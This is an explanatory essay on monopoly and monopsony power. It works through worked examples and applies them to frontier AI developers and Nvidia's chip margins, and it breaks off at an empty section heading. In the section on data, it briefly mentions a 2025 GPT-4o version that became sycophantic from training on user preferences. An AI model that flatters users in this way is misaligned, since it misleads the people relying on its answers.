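# Monopoly and monopsony power as a mental model, applied to AI markets

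## What monopoly and monopsony power are, and how Super Thinking uses them

Monopoly power is a seller's ability to hold its price above what one more unit costs to make. Monopsony power is a buyer's ability to hold the price it pays below what the purchase is worth to it. Economists usually have in mind an employer paying wages. Both are forms of market power, the ability to move a price in one's own favour and profit from doing so. A single seller (a monopoly) and a single buyer (a monopsony) are the extreme cases, and most firms with market power have rivals. Both ideas now come up often in debates about whether a few AI developers will end up controlling the most capable models, whether the chip designer Nvidia can charge what it likes, and whether AI companies pay researchers less than their work is worth.

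Market power is also used outside economics, as a "mental model". Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the internet privacy company DuckDuckGo, and Lauren McCann, a statistician, gave it a chapter in *Super Thinking* (2019), their handbook of such models. Sloww's *100+ Mental Models from Super Thinking by Gabriel Weinberg & Lauren McCann* quotes their loose definition of a mental model as a recurring concept that helps people quickly picture a situation and reuse that picture in similar ones. Many of the models come from a single discipline, but Weinberg and McCann prize them for their "metaphorical value well beyond their originating discipline". Critical mass, for example, comes from nuclear physics, and they apply it to any system in which something builds up to a threshold and then changes sharply.

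Some writers define mental models more strictly than Weinberg and McCann do. Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Super Thinking* points out that Shane Parrish and Rhiannon Beaubien describe them as representations of how things work, whereas Weinberg and McCann also include general phenomena such as multitasking and organisational culture.

The looseness does little harm when the model is a metaphor, as when someone borrows a term from nuclear physics to say that a protest movement has reached critical mass. But someone who calls a chip company a monopoly is making a claim about an actual market, and in economics the word has conditions that evidence can support or refute. It therefore helps to know both what the economics requires and how much of it Super Thinking keeps.

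### From a list of models to a chapter of advice

Weinberg discovered mental models around 2003 in a speech by the investor Charlie Munger, who held that 80 or 90 important models provide most of what a person needs to be worldly-wise. In 2016 he published his own list, *Mental Models I Find Repeatedly Useful*. An early version sorts 186 concepts by how often they came up for him: 61 frequently, 41 occasionally and 84 "rarely, though still repeatedly". Market power is in the last group. Weinberg defines it there in the standard way, as a firm's ability to raise its price profitably over marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit).

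Monopoly and monopsony have no entries of their own. Weinberg mentions them in brackets, next to lock-in, as relatives of the "winner take all market", a market that tends towards one dominant player. This grouping is slightly awkward because monopoly power can also come from a patent or from being the only pharmacy in a small town. Monopsony fits even less well, since a monopsonist is a buyer and a definition about raising prices over cost covers only sellers.

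The ratings are interesting too. "Sustainable competitive advantage", meaning structural factors that let a firm outcompete its rivals for many years, gets the top rating. An economist might well suspect that a firm with such an advantage has market power, and would want to know what its customers pay for it. Weinberg's list does have a term for part of that cost, deadweight loss, but under a different heading, "Market Failure", and with the lowest rating. (He added that he was not endorsing any of the concepts as good, only reporting that they had helped him.)

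Market power had become more prominent by the time of the book. In Sloww's numbering, the last 33 of the 338 models in *Super Thinking* belong to chapter 9, "Flex Your Market Power". Sam Thomas Davies reproduces the chapter's takeaways in *Super Thinking by Gabriel Weinberg and Lauren McCann*. Weinberg and McCann tell readers to find a "secret" and build a career or organisation around it. Paul Minors's summary of the book explains a secret as something important that most people do not yet know or believe. Readers should then search for product/market fit, the point when customers are actively asking for more, and change course if nothing is working after some time. Once they have something, they should "build a moat around yourself and your organization". A moat is business slang for whatever protects a firm's profits from competitors. After that, they should stay paranoid and watch for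 disruptive innovations.

This is sensible enough advice for a founder, but none of the takeaways mentions prices or customers who go without. Weinberg and McCann are writing for people who want market power, while a regulator would start from the people on the other side of the deal. A founder and a regulator can agree on every fact about a firm and still disagree about whether its moat is good news. *Market Power* (Haltom, 2015), an explainer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, says economists mainly object that the firm makes too little, so some people who value the product at more than it costs to produce never get it. They are less bothered that high prices move money from consumers to producers, which people outside economics often don't realize.

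### The monopolist's arithmetic

To see where the lost output comes from, suppose each unit of a product costs 20 to make, however many a firm makes, and demand follows the line P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units people buy at that price. They buy 10 units at a price of 90 and 50 units at a price of 50.

If many firms can make the product, a firm charging 30 loses its customers to one charging 29, and firms keep undercutting each other until the price falls to 20. At that price, people buy 80 units.

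A lone seller has no rival to undercut it, but to sell more it must lower the price for everyone. Its revenue is P × Q, or 100Q − Q², so one more unit adds roughly 100 − 2Q. The firm gains by expanding until that figure falls to the unit cost of 20, at Q = 40. The price is then 60 and the profit is 40 × (60 − 20) = 1,600. To sell a forty-first unit, the firm would have to cut the price to 59. It would gain 59 from the new buyer but lose 1 on each of the other 40 units, so its revenue would rise by only 19, which is less than the unit's cost of 20.

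Economists measure the damage with surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, plus the sellers' profit. Under competition, the surplus is a triangle 80 units wide and 80 high, worth 3,200, and buyers get all of it. Under monopoly, the buyers' triangle shrinks to 800 and the firm takes 1,600. The remaining 800 is lost. It is the surplus buyers would have had from units 41 to 80, each worth between 20 and 60 to them. Haltom's point is about this loss rather than the 1,600 in profit that a founder would see in this market.

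In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed measuring how far a seller is from perfect competition as price minus marginal cost, divided by price. This measure, the Lerner index, is zero under perfect competition. In this example it is (60 − 20) / 60, or 0.67.

The index has a useful link to customers' behaviour. The elasticity of demand is the percentage of sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by one per cent. At a price of 60, a one per cent rise is 0.6, which loses the firm 0.6 of its 40 units, or 1.5 per cent, so the elasticity is 1.5. The revenue from one more unit always equals P × (1 − 1/e), where e is the elasticity. A firm that maximises profit sets this equal to marginal cost, and rearranging gives

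(P − marginal cost) / P = 1/e.

One divided by 1.5 is 0.67, as it should be. A seller is limited by how readily its customers leave, and the number of rivals matters only to the extent that it gives them somewhere to go. K-State Libraries' *Monopoly and Market Power*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of McDonald's, which is the only seller of Big Macs but not a monopoly, because there are plenty of other hamburgers. It may have a little monopoly power over people who particularly like Big Macs.

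Elasticities measured in a real market can mislead because a firm with monopoly power may already have raised its price to the point where customers start to look around. At the monopoly price of 60, buyers are fairly quick to leave, but at the competitive price of 20 the elasticity is only 0.25. It is therefore a mistake to treat evidence that customers would switch if the price rose further as proof that the firm lacks power. Antitrust lawyers call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case about du Pont, the chemical company that made cellophane.

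The example also rests on an assumption that favours competition, namely that one big firm and many small ones have the same costs. Hill, in *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 15*, takes up the point by way of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*. Marshall thought that a single large producer would generally have lower total expenses than a multitude of small rivals, and would spend more on better methods because it could be sure of reaping the whole benefit. (In the limiting case, a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two or more could.)

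A monopoly can produce more total surplus than competition if its costs are low enough. With a marginal cost of c, the monopolist charges (100 + c) / 2, and total surplus is three-eighths of (100 − c)². That exceeds the competitive 3,200 once c falls below about 7.6. So a monopolist that could make the product for 7 where small rivals need 20 would leave society as a whole slightly better off, but its customers would be worse off because they would pay 53.50 instead of 20.

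Weinberg and McCann's founder can also argue that if the product exists only because the founder found a secret, the fair comparison is with no product at all, and by that standard even the monopoly creates 2,400 of surplus. Patent law grants inventors monopolies for roughly this reason. The argument defends the secret better than the moat, because the moat only stops others from copying the new product that the secret made possible. Still, a founder might not have looked for the secret without some hope of a moat. How much protection is needed to get a product invented depends on the particular market and can't be determined from the diagram.

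### The employer's arithmetic

The word "monopsony" first appeared in Joan Robinson's *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). Robinson, a Cambridge economist, got it from her colleague Bertrand Hallward, a classicist who formed it from the Greek words for "single" and "buying". Monopsony has always been less familiar than monopoly. In a chapter on how market power arises, Lawrence White, an economist at New York University, writes almost entirely about sellers, noting that comparable issues apply to buyers but come up less often. O'Reilly's *Monopsony*, a textbook extract, gives some clear examples: fisheries with only one buyer for the catch, American baseball teams that act as a group when hiring players, and makers of advanced weapons who can legally sell only to the federal government.

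A monopsonist's calculation is a monopolist's in reverse. Suppose each worker adds 100 to an employer's revenue (the marginal revenue product), and attracting L workers takes a wage of 20 + L. The first worker will come for 21 and the fortieth for 60. If many employers compete, rivals will outbid any wage below 100, so the wage rises to 100 and 80 people have jobs.

Now suppose there is only one employer, and it pays every worker the same wage. Its wage bill is L × (20 + L), so one more worker adds roughly 20 + 2L. Penn State's *Other Forms of Market Power* calls this marginal expenditure, the money a buyer must spend to get one more unit. At L = 40, the wage is 60 and marginal expenditure is 100. The forty-first worker would accept 61, well under the 100 the employer would gain from the hire. But the employer would also have to pay the other 40 workers 1 more each, so the hire would cost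 101.

So the employer takes on half as many people as a competitive market would and pays them 60 instead of 100. It gains 1,600. Workers lose 2,400, and the difference of 800 is again pure waste: jobs that people would have taken for less than the value of the work. The markdown is the gap between what a worker adds and the wage, here divided by the wage, and it comes to (100 − 60) / 60 = 0.67. That is one divided by the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage of workers that an employer loses when it cuts the wage by one per cent, which at this point is 1.5. (Some economists divide the gap by the worker's product and would get 0.4 from the same facts, so it pays to check before comparing two estimates.)

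A minimum wage can therefore raise employment when an employer has monopsony power. If the law sets a floor of 80, the employer can no longer lower the wage it pays by hiring fewer people. Each hire up to the sixtieth costs 80, so it employs 60 people instead of 40. In a competitive market, a floor above 100 would eliminate jobs.

The loss of jobs depends on the employer paying everyone the same wage. If the employer could find out the least each person would accept and pay exactly that, the forty-first worker would cost only 61, and it would keep hiring up to 80 workers. No jobs would be lost, but the workers would be worse off than under a single wage because the whole surplus would go to the employer. Full employment therefore does not prove that an employer has no power over wages where people negotiate their pay individually.

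Workers can have market power too. Someone with a rare skill who has followed the advice to build a personal moat is harder to replace than the interchangeable workers in the example. When such a person negotiates with an employer that has few rivals, theory gives only a range for the wage, from the least the worker would accept to the most the employer would pay. Where the wage falls in that range depends on bargaining.

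An employer can have monopsony power even when it has many competitors, so the model applies beyond company towns, which are rare. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a firm that paid 99 when others paid 100 would lose all its staff at once. In practice, people stay, at least for a while, because looking for another job takes time and the new one might turn out worse. They also value different things, such as a short commute, a team they like or a project they believe in, and a slightly better offer elsewhere does not make up for losing them. An employer that trims wages therefore loses only some of its workers, which is enough to give it monopsony power. If the elasticity of labour supply were 4, the markdown would be 25 per cent of the wage, and a worker who adds 100 would earn 80. At an elasticity of 9, the same worker would earn 90. The elasticity can be high or low even for an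 employer with many competitors, so estimating it requires evidence about how workers respond to pay.

### Three tests for a real market

In real markets, nobody can observe the demand curve directly. White (2013), in *Monopoly and Dominant Firms*, writes that it is not trivial to define a real-world monopoly or to identify one. The two examples suggest three things to look for, each of which can mislead on its own.

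One test is the gap between price and marginal cost (the Lerner index) or, for an employer, between what a worker adds and what the worker is paid (the markdown). A large gap shows that customers or workers cannot go elsewhere without losing something, but not that the firm is making unusual profits. If the monopolist above had first spent 1,600 on research, it would only break even, but its index would still be 0.67. This is common for drugs and software, because the first copy is expensive and the rest are nearly free. For employers, it is hard to measure what one person adds when a whole team made the product.

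A second test is whether the firm is holding back output or hiring. The monopolist in the example could profitably make a forty-first unit if it did not have to lower the price of the others. An industry of many competing firms whose factories can make only 40 units between them would also charge 60, with the same margin over running costs. But every factory would be running at full capacity, and the profit would be a scarcity rent, which lasts only until supply can expand. Because the price is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires checking whether firms are using all their capacity and adding to it as fast as they can. The warning about individually negotiated pay applies here too, since a firm that can negotiate separately with each customer or worker has little reason to hold back output or hiring.

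At a price of 60, anyone else who can make the product for 20 can profit by entering the market. A monopoly therefore lasts only behind a barrier to entry (or "moat"), a cost or obstacle that newcomers face and established firms do not. How far entry lowers the price depends on how the firms compete. Two sellers of identical goods who compete on price will undercut each other all the way to 20. If they choose how much to produce instead, as in the model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, the price with n firms is 20 + 80 / (n + 1), which is about 47 with two firms and 28 with nine. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to the price unless one also knows what they compete on. A rival who needs five years to get started also leaves the high price in place for those five years. In a labor market, the entrant is another firm trying to hire the same worker. If the worker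 earns 60, any firm where they would add 100 can offer 70 and still gain 30. A low wage therefore persists only if no such firm exists, the worker does not hear of the offer, or the worker does not want to move.

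## Whether frontier AI development tends towards monopoly

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the best capability available. These frontier developers compete for customers, so the market is not strictly a monopoly, but people disagree about whether the competition can last. Those who doubt it often say that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than two. Formally, if C(Q) is the cost of producing Q units, then C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) however two firms split Q into Q₁ and Q₂.

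### The case for concentration

Before ChatGPT came out, Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where they are very expensive to develop and network effects are strong. (A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join.) Governments responded to earlier natural monopolies, such as railways, electric grids and telephone networks, by regulating their prices and service. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman extended the argument to the whole AI supply chain, from chips and cloud computing to models and the applications built on them.

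The cost argument starts with training, which a developer pays for before it has any customers. OpenAI has put the cost of training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, at more than $100 million. Answering a question with the finished model is cheap by comparison, so the average cost per answer falls as more people use it. A newcomer with a tenth of the users has to recover the same training cost from a tenth of the revenue.

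The other argument is that the first product in a market collects data from real customers before anyone else can. Its developer uses the data to improve the model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Narechania and Sitaraman repeat Narechania's warning that such a product may gain "an insurmountable lead" over would-be competitors.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add economies of scope. A developer can sell one general-purpose model for copyediting, checking code and planning holidays without training a new one for each. But they also found competition "fierce" at the time. In September 2023 GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers, and the top model was expected to beat the runner-up only about 52 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI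 reached third place 17 months after its founding.

Korinek and Vipra worry that competition in AI may be an early stage of what they call market tipping. Many digital platforms of the early 2000s competed fiercely and lost a lot of money for years, until most gave up and the few survivors started to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra see the same economies of scale in AI and the same reluctance among users to switch, but much weaker network effects, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. They also say that, unlike the platforms, a lab with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster, so a small lead could grow. Whether it did would depend partly on how long the leader kept its best model to itself, because rivals can do research with any model they can buy.

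Companies that dominate one market might also extend their power into frontier AI. Economists call this vertical integration when the markets are stages of the same supply chain. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and builds them into its office software. A newcomer may therefore have to buy from its competitors, as well as find scarce chips and researchers. But integration can also lower prices, because a combined firm adds one markup, while two separate firms would each add their own.

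Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, will keep the market competitive. Businesses that use these models at scale still need the big cloud companies, and a dominant firm can give software away to strengthen its hold on another market. Google's Android is open source, yet Google and Apple have the only viable operating systems for phones.

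### Goldstein and Salib's reply

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by a philosopher and a law professor, is the most direct reply to the earlier analyses. It points out that those analyses were written before cheap models began to follow closely behind the leading ones and before developers changed how they train models.

Fast following means matching the leading model some months later at much lower cost. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, which was far better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. They acknowledge that this figure leaves out the research behind the model, but note that OpenAI's figure does too. They also say that DeepSeek caught up in "just a year", but the two models were released about 21 months apart.

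They give two reasons to expect more of this. The first is that better techniques halve the cost of training a model to a given standard about every eight months, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, waiting six months saves only about 40 per cent, so a model that cost a billion dollars to train would still cost about $600 million. Their argument therefore depends largely on the second reason, that capability rises slowly with computing power. The last bit of improvement takes an enormous increase in computing power, so a developer can spend far less by accepting a slightly less capable model, though customers may not accept it.

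On data, Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need well-designed problems and simulated environments for this, and customers' conversations are of little use. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise calls the fear of monopoly through data overstated.

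This is a good answer to the data argument, and Korinek and Vipra had already said that user data was not the main source of improvement. It is a much weaker answer to the cost argument, because simulated environments also cost money. User data might matter again for work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib themselves imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands.

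Goldstein and Salib add that the products differ. One customer prefers the personality of Anthropic's Claude, another finds ChatGPT better at mathematics, and some will pay for both. Finally, they argue that a little market power is useful. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, and who hold that firms innovate most when competition is strong enough to push them but still leaves some profit to win. A leader earns high profits for a few months, followers compete them away, and the leader has to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib think the present level of concentration might be close to ideal. That could be right, but they don't estimate how many months of profit it takes to get a frontier model built, so the same argument could justify a market with two labs or with ten.

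### What happened to OpenAI's prices

As evidence of competition, Goldstein and Salib say that OpenAI's best available model in January 2025, o3, cost $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that developers bill for), and that in August the better GPT-5 cost $1.25. The January date is wrong, because OpenAI (2025) released o3 on April 16. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks model prices, recorded an 80 per cent cut in o3's price on June 10. The OpenAI forum post announcing the cut, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* by edwinarbus (2025), described the "same exact model". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists GPT-5's price. A comparison starting in January would have to use the older o1, whose price Willison also listed.

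| Model and date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| o1, January 2025 | $15 | $60 |
| o3, from April 16 | $10 | $40 |
| o3, from June 10 | $2 | $8 |
| GPT-5, from August 7 | $1.25 | $10 |

Most of the eightfold price drop therefore came two months before GPT-5, when OpenAI cut o3's price without changing the model. By the time GPT-5 launched, its output cost more than o3's. This corrected history is arguably better evidence of competition than the original claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* noted that Google's Gemini was much cheaper than o3 at similar performance before the cut. For shorter prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro already cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same prices OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.

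OpenAI said it cut the price because it had made o3 cheaper to run, and a monopolist also lowers its price when its costs fall (in the earlier example, by half of the saving). If running costs had not changed, and $2 was enough to cover them, then the Lerner index at the old input price was at least 0.8. So the price cut could reflect better engineering or the end of a large markup, and working out how much each contributed would require knowing OpenAI's costs.

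### How many developers the market can pay for

The earlier example can show how training costs limit the number of competitors. Demand is still P = 100 − Q and each unit still costs 20 to make, but every firm must now pay a fixed cost to enter. If firms choose how much to produce, as in Cournot's model, each of n firms earns (80 / (n + 1))² before subtracting the fixed cost. That is 1,600 for a single firm, 711 each for two, 400 each for three, 256 each for four and 178 each for five.

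| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that can cover it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 60 |
| 500 | 2 | 47 |
| 250 | 4 | 36 |

With twice as many buyers, every firm's profit would double, and a fixed cost of 500 would leave room for four firms instead of two. The number of firms a market can support therefore depends on the fixed cost relative to the size of the market. Goldstein and Salib make the same point with OpenAI's accounts, comparing a training run of perhaps $1 billion and running costs of perhaps $5 billion with more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

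The table also shows how much room fast following could make for competitors. If the cost of training to a given standard halves every eight months, a fixed cost of 1,000 becomes 250 after sixteen months, and a market with room for one firm has room for four. But 250 is the cost of matching a model that was the best sixteen months ago. The cost of training the newest model has been rising, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models grew about threefold a year. If buyers accept a model some months behind the newest, the number of firms that can compete depends on the followers' falling costs. But if buyers insist on the newest model, the market has to grow as fast as the leaders' costs to support the same number of labs.

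All three markets in the table are technically natural monopolies, because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost again. With a fixed cost of 250, four firms together spend 1,000 where one would spend 250. Total surplus after fixed costs is 2,072 with four firms, slightly below the 2,150 under monopoly, but buyers get 2,048 of it instead of 800. So even if AI meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, customers may not be better off with one lab. McNish (2026) argues that writers have turned natural monopoly into a "unicorn" that exists only in theory, and proposes a five-part test for deciding when regulation makes sense.

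The number of survivors also depends on how firms compete. If they sell identical products and compete on price, the price falls to 20 and no firm recovers even a small fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to this in 2024, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. Customers benefit from such a price war, but some of the firms will probably drop out. Differences between products let each lab charge a little more than its running costs, so they matter more to Goldstein and Salib's case than its brief treatment of them suggests.

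The same difficulty affects their scenario for 2045, in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and profit margins of about 1 per cent. If prices barely exceed the cost of energy and computing, little is left to pay for the next model, so the scenario works only if training has become very cheap relative to sales.

### Prices, revenue and losses

The cost of a given level of capability has fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of a given amount of output from GPT-4 fell by 92 per cent in less than 18 months, while OpenAI released six updates that made the model better and faster. This is the cost of using a model, so it doesn't directly show that training a competitor has become cheaper. But once 14 companies offered better models than the original GPT-4, OpenAI could hardly have kept charging early-2023 prices for it.

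Open-weight developers such as Meta and DeepSeek have also stayed close to the frontier. According to Goldstein and Salib, they consistently offer models that would have been among the best in the world six months earlier.

Many customers still pay for the leaders' closed models. By March 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite. But revenue alone does not show why customers pay. Some need a model that is months ahead in capability, while others may prefer a familiar product or not want to run a model themselves. A better test would be how many customers leave when a follower releases a good model and the leading lab does not cut its price.

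Frontier developers also operate at a significant loss. They could still have market power, because research spending can wipe out a monopolist's profit without reducing its markup, as in the earlier example. Losses may come from a price war, or from a firm buying market share in the hope of a monopoly later, as many platforms did. They may also come from research that will pay off under any market structure. To tell these apart, we need to know the margin on each sale and the purpose of the rest of the spending.

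Goldstein and Salib think the labs' losses mostly reflect investment in research and growth, and that earlier models may well have paid for themselves. They may be right, but if a lab must keep spending on research to stay at the frontier, that research is part of its fixed cost, and comparing revenue with the cost of one training run understates the barrier to entry. Korinek and Vipra note that published training costs usually leave out even the trial runs.

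It is also unclear how much of the progress made by trailing AI companies depends on the leaders. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing so. But we can't tell from the accusation how much of a trailing company's progress comes from distillation rather than its own techniques.

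If followers catch up mostly through distillation, fast following is less secure than Goldstein and Salib suggest, because leading labs could slow their followers by restricting access to their models. Followers would also be using research the leaders paid for, which could weaken the leaders' incentive to do it. If followers rely mostly on their own techniques, cutting off access would not hold them back for long.

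### Agreements to slow down

Even a market with room for several labs can behave like a monopoly if the labs agree not to compete. In the four-firm example, each firm makes 16 units and earns 256 before its fixed cost. If all four agree to make only 10, the price rises from 36 to 60 and each earns 400. A firm that secretly made 25 while the others kept to 10 would earn 625, so a cartel needs some way to detect cheating.

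Customers could make a similar objection if the leading labs agreed to slow the development of new models. In court, they would have to show that the labs had agreed, since competitors may hold the same opinion independently. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules.

Unlike the cartel in the example, labs that agreed to a slowdown could still sell as many answers from their existing models as customers wanted, but customers would wait longer for better models. The labs would save money by racing less, but any follower outside the agreement would have time to catch up, which would push the leaders' prices down. An agreement that included all the serious followers, or that covered prices, would be much closer to an ordinary cartel.

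The safety argument for coordination concerns harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Suppose each unit in the example did 40 of harm to these bystanders. Its full cost would be 60, and the cartel's price of 60 would happen to be right. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition can push developers to cut corners on safety research, and think safety will have to take priority over the consumer benefits of competition if the risks become serious enough. Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic to slowing down for safety but treat it as a separate question from market power. The incentive to cheat also explains why a lab that sincerely fears the technology might want an agreement instead of pausing alone. But a cartel would choose a price of 60 whether the harm was 40 or zero, so what its members say is weak evidence of how much restraint safety requires.

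US courts have resisted the defence that limiting competition protects safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. AI labs could probably defend sharing safety test results more easily than agreeing on when to train their next models, because sharing results leaves them free to compete.

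## Whether Nvidia has monopoly power over AI chips

Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of AI accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs the chips and the systems around them and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $77.5 billion. Goldstein and Salib see little monopoly power in AI models, but they analyse chips as a separate market and write of Nvidia's "prior near-monopoly" there.

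### Why customers find it hard to leave

The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 98 per cent of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) in 2023. That figure is old, and it leaves out other accelerators, such as the TPUs that Google designs for its own data centres, so Nvidia's share of all accelerators was lower even then.

A large market share protects a seller only if customers can't easily leave, and Nvidia's customers often can't. Many have years of code written for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and would have to rewrite and retest it to use a rival's chips. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*, an analyst note, calls CUDA a moat. Nvidia also sells NVLink, a fast connection that lets many of its chips work together almost as one. A customer with a room full of linked Nvidia chips can't replace them with AMD's one at a time. Nvidia's networking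 revenue was $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 162 per cent in a year, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*.

These switching costs matter most for small customers. If rewriting the software costs $100 million and a rival's chip is $5,000 cheaper, switching saves money only for a customer that needs more than 20,000 chips. A university or a start-up would therefore keep buying from Nvidia at a price that would make Amazon switch.

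### Reading a 75 per cent margin

Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of producing what was sold, divided by revenue. It resembles the Lerner index but uses average production cost instead of marginal cost. If the two were equal, Nvidia's latest gross margin of 74.8 per cent would mean a Lerner index of about 0.75 and an elasticity of demand of about 1.3 (1 / 0.748), so a 1 per cent price rise would reduce Nvidia's unit sales by about 1.3 per cent.

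Average cost can be a poor substitute for marginal cost, though. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia's gross margin was 60.5 per cent. New US export rules had just stopped it selling its H20 chip to China, and it charged about $5 billion of surplus stock and purchase commitments to that quarter. Without those charges, the margin would have been about 73 per cent. Nvidia is unlikely to have lost and regained a large part of its market power within a few months. Average cost can also be lower than marginal cost when factories are full, because one more chip may need a new production line or memory bought at a premium.

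Gross margin also excludes research costs, but Nvidia's are too small to explain much of its margin. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development, about 8 per cent of its revenue. Its operating margin, which also subtracts research, sales and administration costs, has stayed close to two-thirds.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
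|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | 63% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% | 66% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% | 66% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 67% |

Nvidia's profits today are a sign of market power even if they are a fair return on a risk it took long ago. One reason to think they are deserved is that Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006, years before deep learning made it valuable, and its accounts don't include the losses of other chip companies whose bets failed.

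The elasticity of 1.3 is less certain than the margin, because the formula assumes that Nvidia could make more chips if it wanted to. If the earlier seller, with unit costs of 20 and demand of P = 100 − Q, can make only 30 units, it charges 70. That gives an index of 0.71 and an implied elasticity of 1.4, but the true elasticity at that price is 2.3. The seller would cut its price to sell more if it could make more units. And if Nvidia charges less than the price that would match demand to its supply, so that customers have to wait, it could raise its price a little without losing any sales.

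### Rival chips and full factories

Some of Nvidia's customers have alternatives. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and rents TPUs to others. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of them. Amazon rents out its own Trainium chips. AMD sells GPUs on the open market, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts' worth over several years. Goldstein and Salib cite Google, with its TPUs, as a company that entered Nvidia's market from another stage of the supply chain.

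Nvidia's high margin gives its customers a reason to design their own chips. A company that spends $10 billion on Nvidia chips pays roughly $7.5 billion more than they cost to produce, which is more than Nvidia spent on research in the April quarter. Concluding from the spread of custom chips that Nvidia has no market power would be the cellophane fallacy, because Nvidia's high prices may have made those chips worthwhile.

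The other main defence is that Nvidia sells everything its suppliers can make. Nvidia (2025) described cloud GPUs as "sold out" in its November results. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for the next fiscal year and described supply as the constraint. If that is right, part of Nvidia's margin is a scarcity rent, and breaking the company up would not increase chip output that year. Custom designs would not help much in the short run either, because Google's and Amazon's chips also need advanced factories and memory.

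But the scarce inputs are TSMC's production lines and the output of a few memory makers, and the money goes to Nvidia, which owns neither. If Nvidia's designs were interchangeable with AMD's, those suppliers could sell their capacity to the highest bidder and collect most of the rent themselves. Contracts signed before the shortage might delay this, but probably not for years. Nvidia's design, software and networking must therefore be scarce as well, which gives it market power even if it never restricts supply.

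### Telling scarcity from withholding

While factories are full, the price is the same whether one firm owns them or many do. Once there is time to build more, competing firms would expand from 30 units to 80 if new factories cost nothing extra, while a lone seller would stop at 40.

Nvidia's behaviour so far looks more like expansion. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mostly for memory and manufacturing facilities, according to its quarterly filing. By October they had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Production costs also nearly doubled over the year, from about $15 billion to $29 billion a quarter. Some of that increase reflects more expensive components, but Nvidia would find it hard to spend so much more without making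 many more chips.

This still isn't proof, because a monopolist also expands when demand grows. If the number of buyers in the example doubled, the lone seller would raise output from 40 units to 80, and competing firms would raise theirs from 80 to 160. To show withholding, investigators would need to find that Nvidia turned down wafers or memory it could have used profitably, or that it had internal plans to limit supply to support prices. A simpler test will be whether Nvidia keeps its margin after the shortage ends.

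Large supply commitments could also exclude rivals. If Nvidia reserves more memory than it can use, AMD has less to buy and pays more for it. A large reservation alone doesn't show that this is happening, since a company whose sales double every year needs a lot of memory. Stronger evidence would be that Nvidia left reserved capacity idle, or that a supplier had agreed not to serve Nvidia's competitors.

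### The Justice Department's inquiries

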